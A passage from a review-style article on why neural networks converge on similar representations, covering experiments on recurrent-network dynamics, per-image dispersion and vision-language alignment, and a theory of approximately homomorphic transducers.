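| Network width | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalties for complex weights | More alike | More alike | More alike |

(Feature learning is strong in the "rich" regime and weak in the "lazy" one.)

Networks had more similar dynamics when they faced harder tasks, when they were wider, and when Huang and colleagues penalised complicated weights. These results give some support to all three of Huh and colleagues' arguments. They are stronger evidence than a comparison of existing models because the researchers set each factor themselves.

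However, harder tasks also increased feature learning, and when Huang and colleagues varied feature learning directly, more of it made dynamics more alike. Harder tasks may therefore have acted partly by increasing feature learning, rather than by ruling out solutions. When Huang and colleagues tested the effect of width, they scaled the weights to keep feature learning constant as networks grew. They note that widening an ordinary recurrent network often reduces feature learning, which can make dynamics less alike across networks.

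The weights are harder to reconcile with contravariance theory. If all the units matched, we would expect the reordered weights to become more alike on harder tasks, but they became less alike. This does not directly refute the theory, because the networks were probably not minimal and did not use the nonlinearities that Yamins and Nayebi mainly study. Huang and colleagues also measured absolute differences between weights, so the distance could have increased just because the weights grew larger on harder tasks.

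These results do not apply directly to the Platonic hypothesis, which concerns static representations. When Huang and colleagues compared representations with a measure based on canonical correlation, the four factors had different effects than they had on dynamics. DSA also has no separate term for inputs, so adding input channels might have made the fitted rules more alike without making the networks' internal rules more alike.

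Other experiments show that networks can solve the same task in different ways. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports qualitatively different solutions in networks with identical training settings. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports several internal structures for the same task and loss.

*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* uses a training method that penalises similarity to earlier networks. The unusual solutions it produced sometimes did better than ordinary ones in difficult, unfamiliar conditions, so the tasks did not force networks into the usual solution. Ordinary training must have favoured it, which supports the view that convergence comes from a bias in training, whether towards simplicity or something else.

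A defender of contravariance theory could reply that these tasks are too easy. Testing that reply requires a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on how similar the solutions are. Yamins and Nayebi's m is such a measure in principle, but calculating it means finding the smallest number of units that any suitable network could use, which is impractical for large networks.

### Inputs that raise or lower agreement

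The choice of inputs can also change a score, even when the networks stay the same. In *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026) looked for individual images on which vision models agree. They used the same 1,024 images and captions as Huh and colleagues, and four vision transformers with different training objectives.

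1. Scale each model's activations to the same overall size.
2. Rotate all four sets of activations to fit a common average as closely as possible.
3. For each image, measure how far each model's activations lie from the average. The image's dispersion is the mean of these distances.
4. Select images with low, high or random dispersion, and compare the vision models with language models that received the captions.

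Images with low dispersion gave much higher alignment with language models, sometimes up to twice as high, as measured by a local version of CKA that uses each input's ten nearest neighbours. Removing the quarter of images with the highest dispersion raised alignment in every pair of models, while removing the quarter with the lowest reduced it.

This result supports the view that convergence depends on the data as well as the networks. Model size and number of tasks cannot easily explain it, since the models stayed the same. But networks may agree on some images because the objective constrains the representations of those images more tightly, or because the images have simple features that any network would pick up. Hosseini and colleagues leave open which image features are responsible.

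Two of the four vision models were versions of CLIP, which learns from captions. The average may therefore favour images that are easy to describe, which could have raised alignment with language models even for the vision models trained without captions. The distances in step 3 are also not adjusted for how far an image lies from the centre of the activations, so images with weak, unremarkable activations might have low dispersion for that reason alone.

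To check whether dispersion is specific to one model, Hosseini and colleagues calculated it from three models and used it to predict how far the fourth would be from their average. The correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.43, so dispersion explained about 4% to 18% of the variation. Images differ in how consistently models represent them, but dispersion leaves most of each model's deviation unexplained.

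Huh and colleagues changed the captions instead, using a language model to shorten detailed image descriptions. Alignment between vision and language models was higher with the more detailed captions. This fits their view that agreement depends on how much information the image and text share. However, longer captions also differ in style and in how many objects they mention, so the amount of information was not the only thing that changed.

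### Minimal models of the environment

Identifiability arguments usually describe perfect networks, but real networks make small errors that differ from one network to another. In *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, Cifuentes (2026) asks whether systems that behave almost identically must also have almost the same internal structure.

Cifuentes uses transducers to represent the model a network might contain of its environment. A transducer is a system with hidden states that receives actions and produces outputs with certain probabilities. For example, a transducer needs only two states to output 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on while the action is "continue", and to pause when the action is "stay". A transducer with four states can behave the same way, and merging its states in pairs gives the two-state version.

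The answer depends on the type of transducer.

- **Standard transducers** have no such guarantee. For some behaviours, there are implementations that no approximate merging of states can reconcile.
- **Linear transducers** represent states as vectors and update them with matrices. For a given behaviour, the smallest one is unique up to an invertible linear map. If the behaviour needs only a finite number of dimensions, the smallest transducers for sufficiently similar behaviours have a similar structure, with an error proportional to the difference in behaviour.
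- **Predictive transducers** have a next state that depends only on the current state, the action and the output. They have a similar guarantee, provided that their states are distinct enough.

This strengthens the identifiability explanation by showing that small differences in what two networks have learned need not lead to large differences in structure. For similar behaviour to imply similar structure, however, the systems must also be minimal and of the right type, much as contravariance theory requires minimal networks.

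For linear transducers, the predicted match is again only up to a linear map, so it does not explain why networks share neighbours or distances. The result applies to neural networks only if they contain transducers of these types. Cifuentes cites experiments that found predictive structure in the residual streams of transformers, but knows of none that found minimal linear transducers. He suggests repeating the experiments to look for them.
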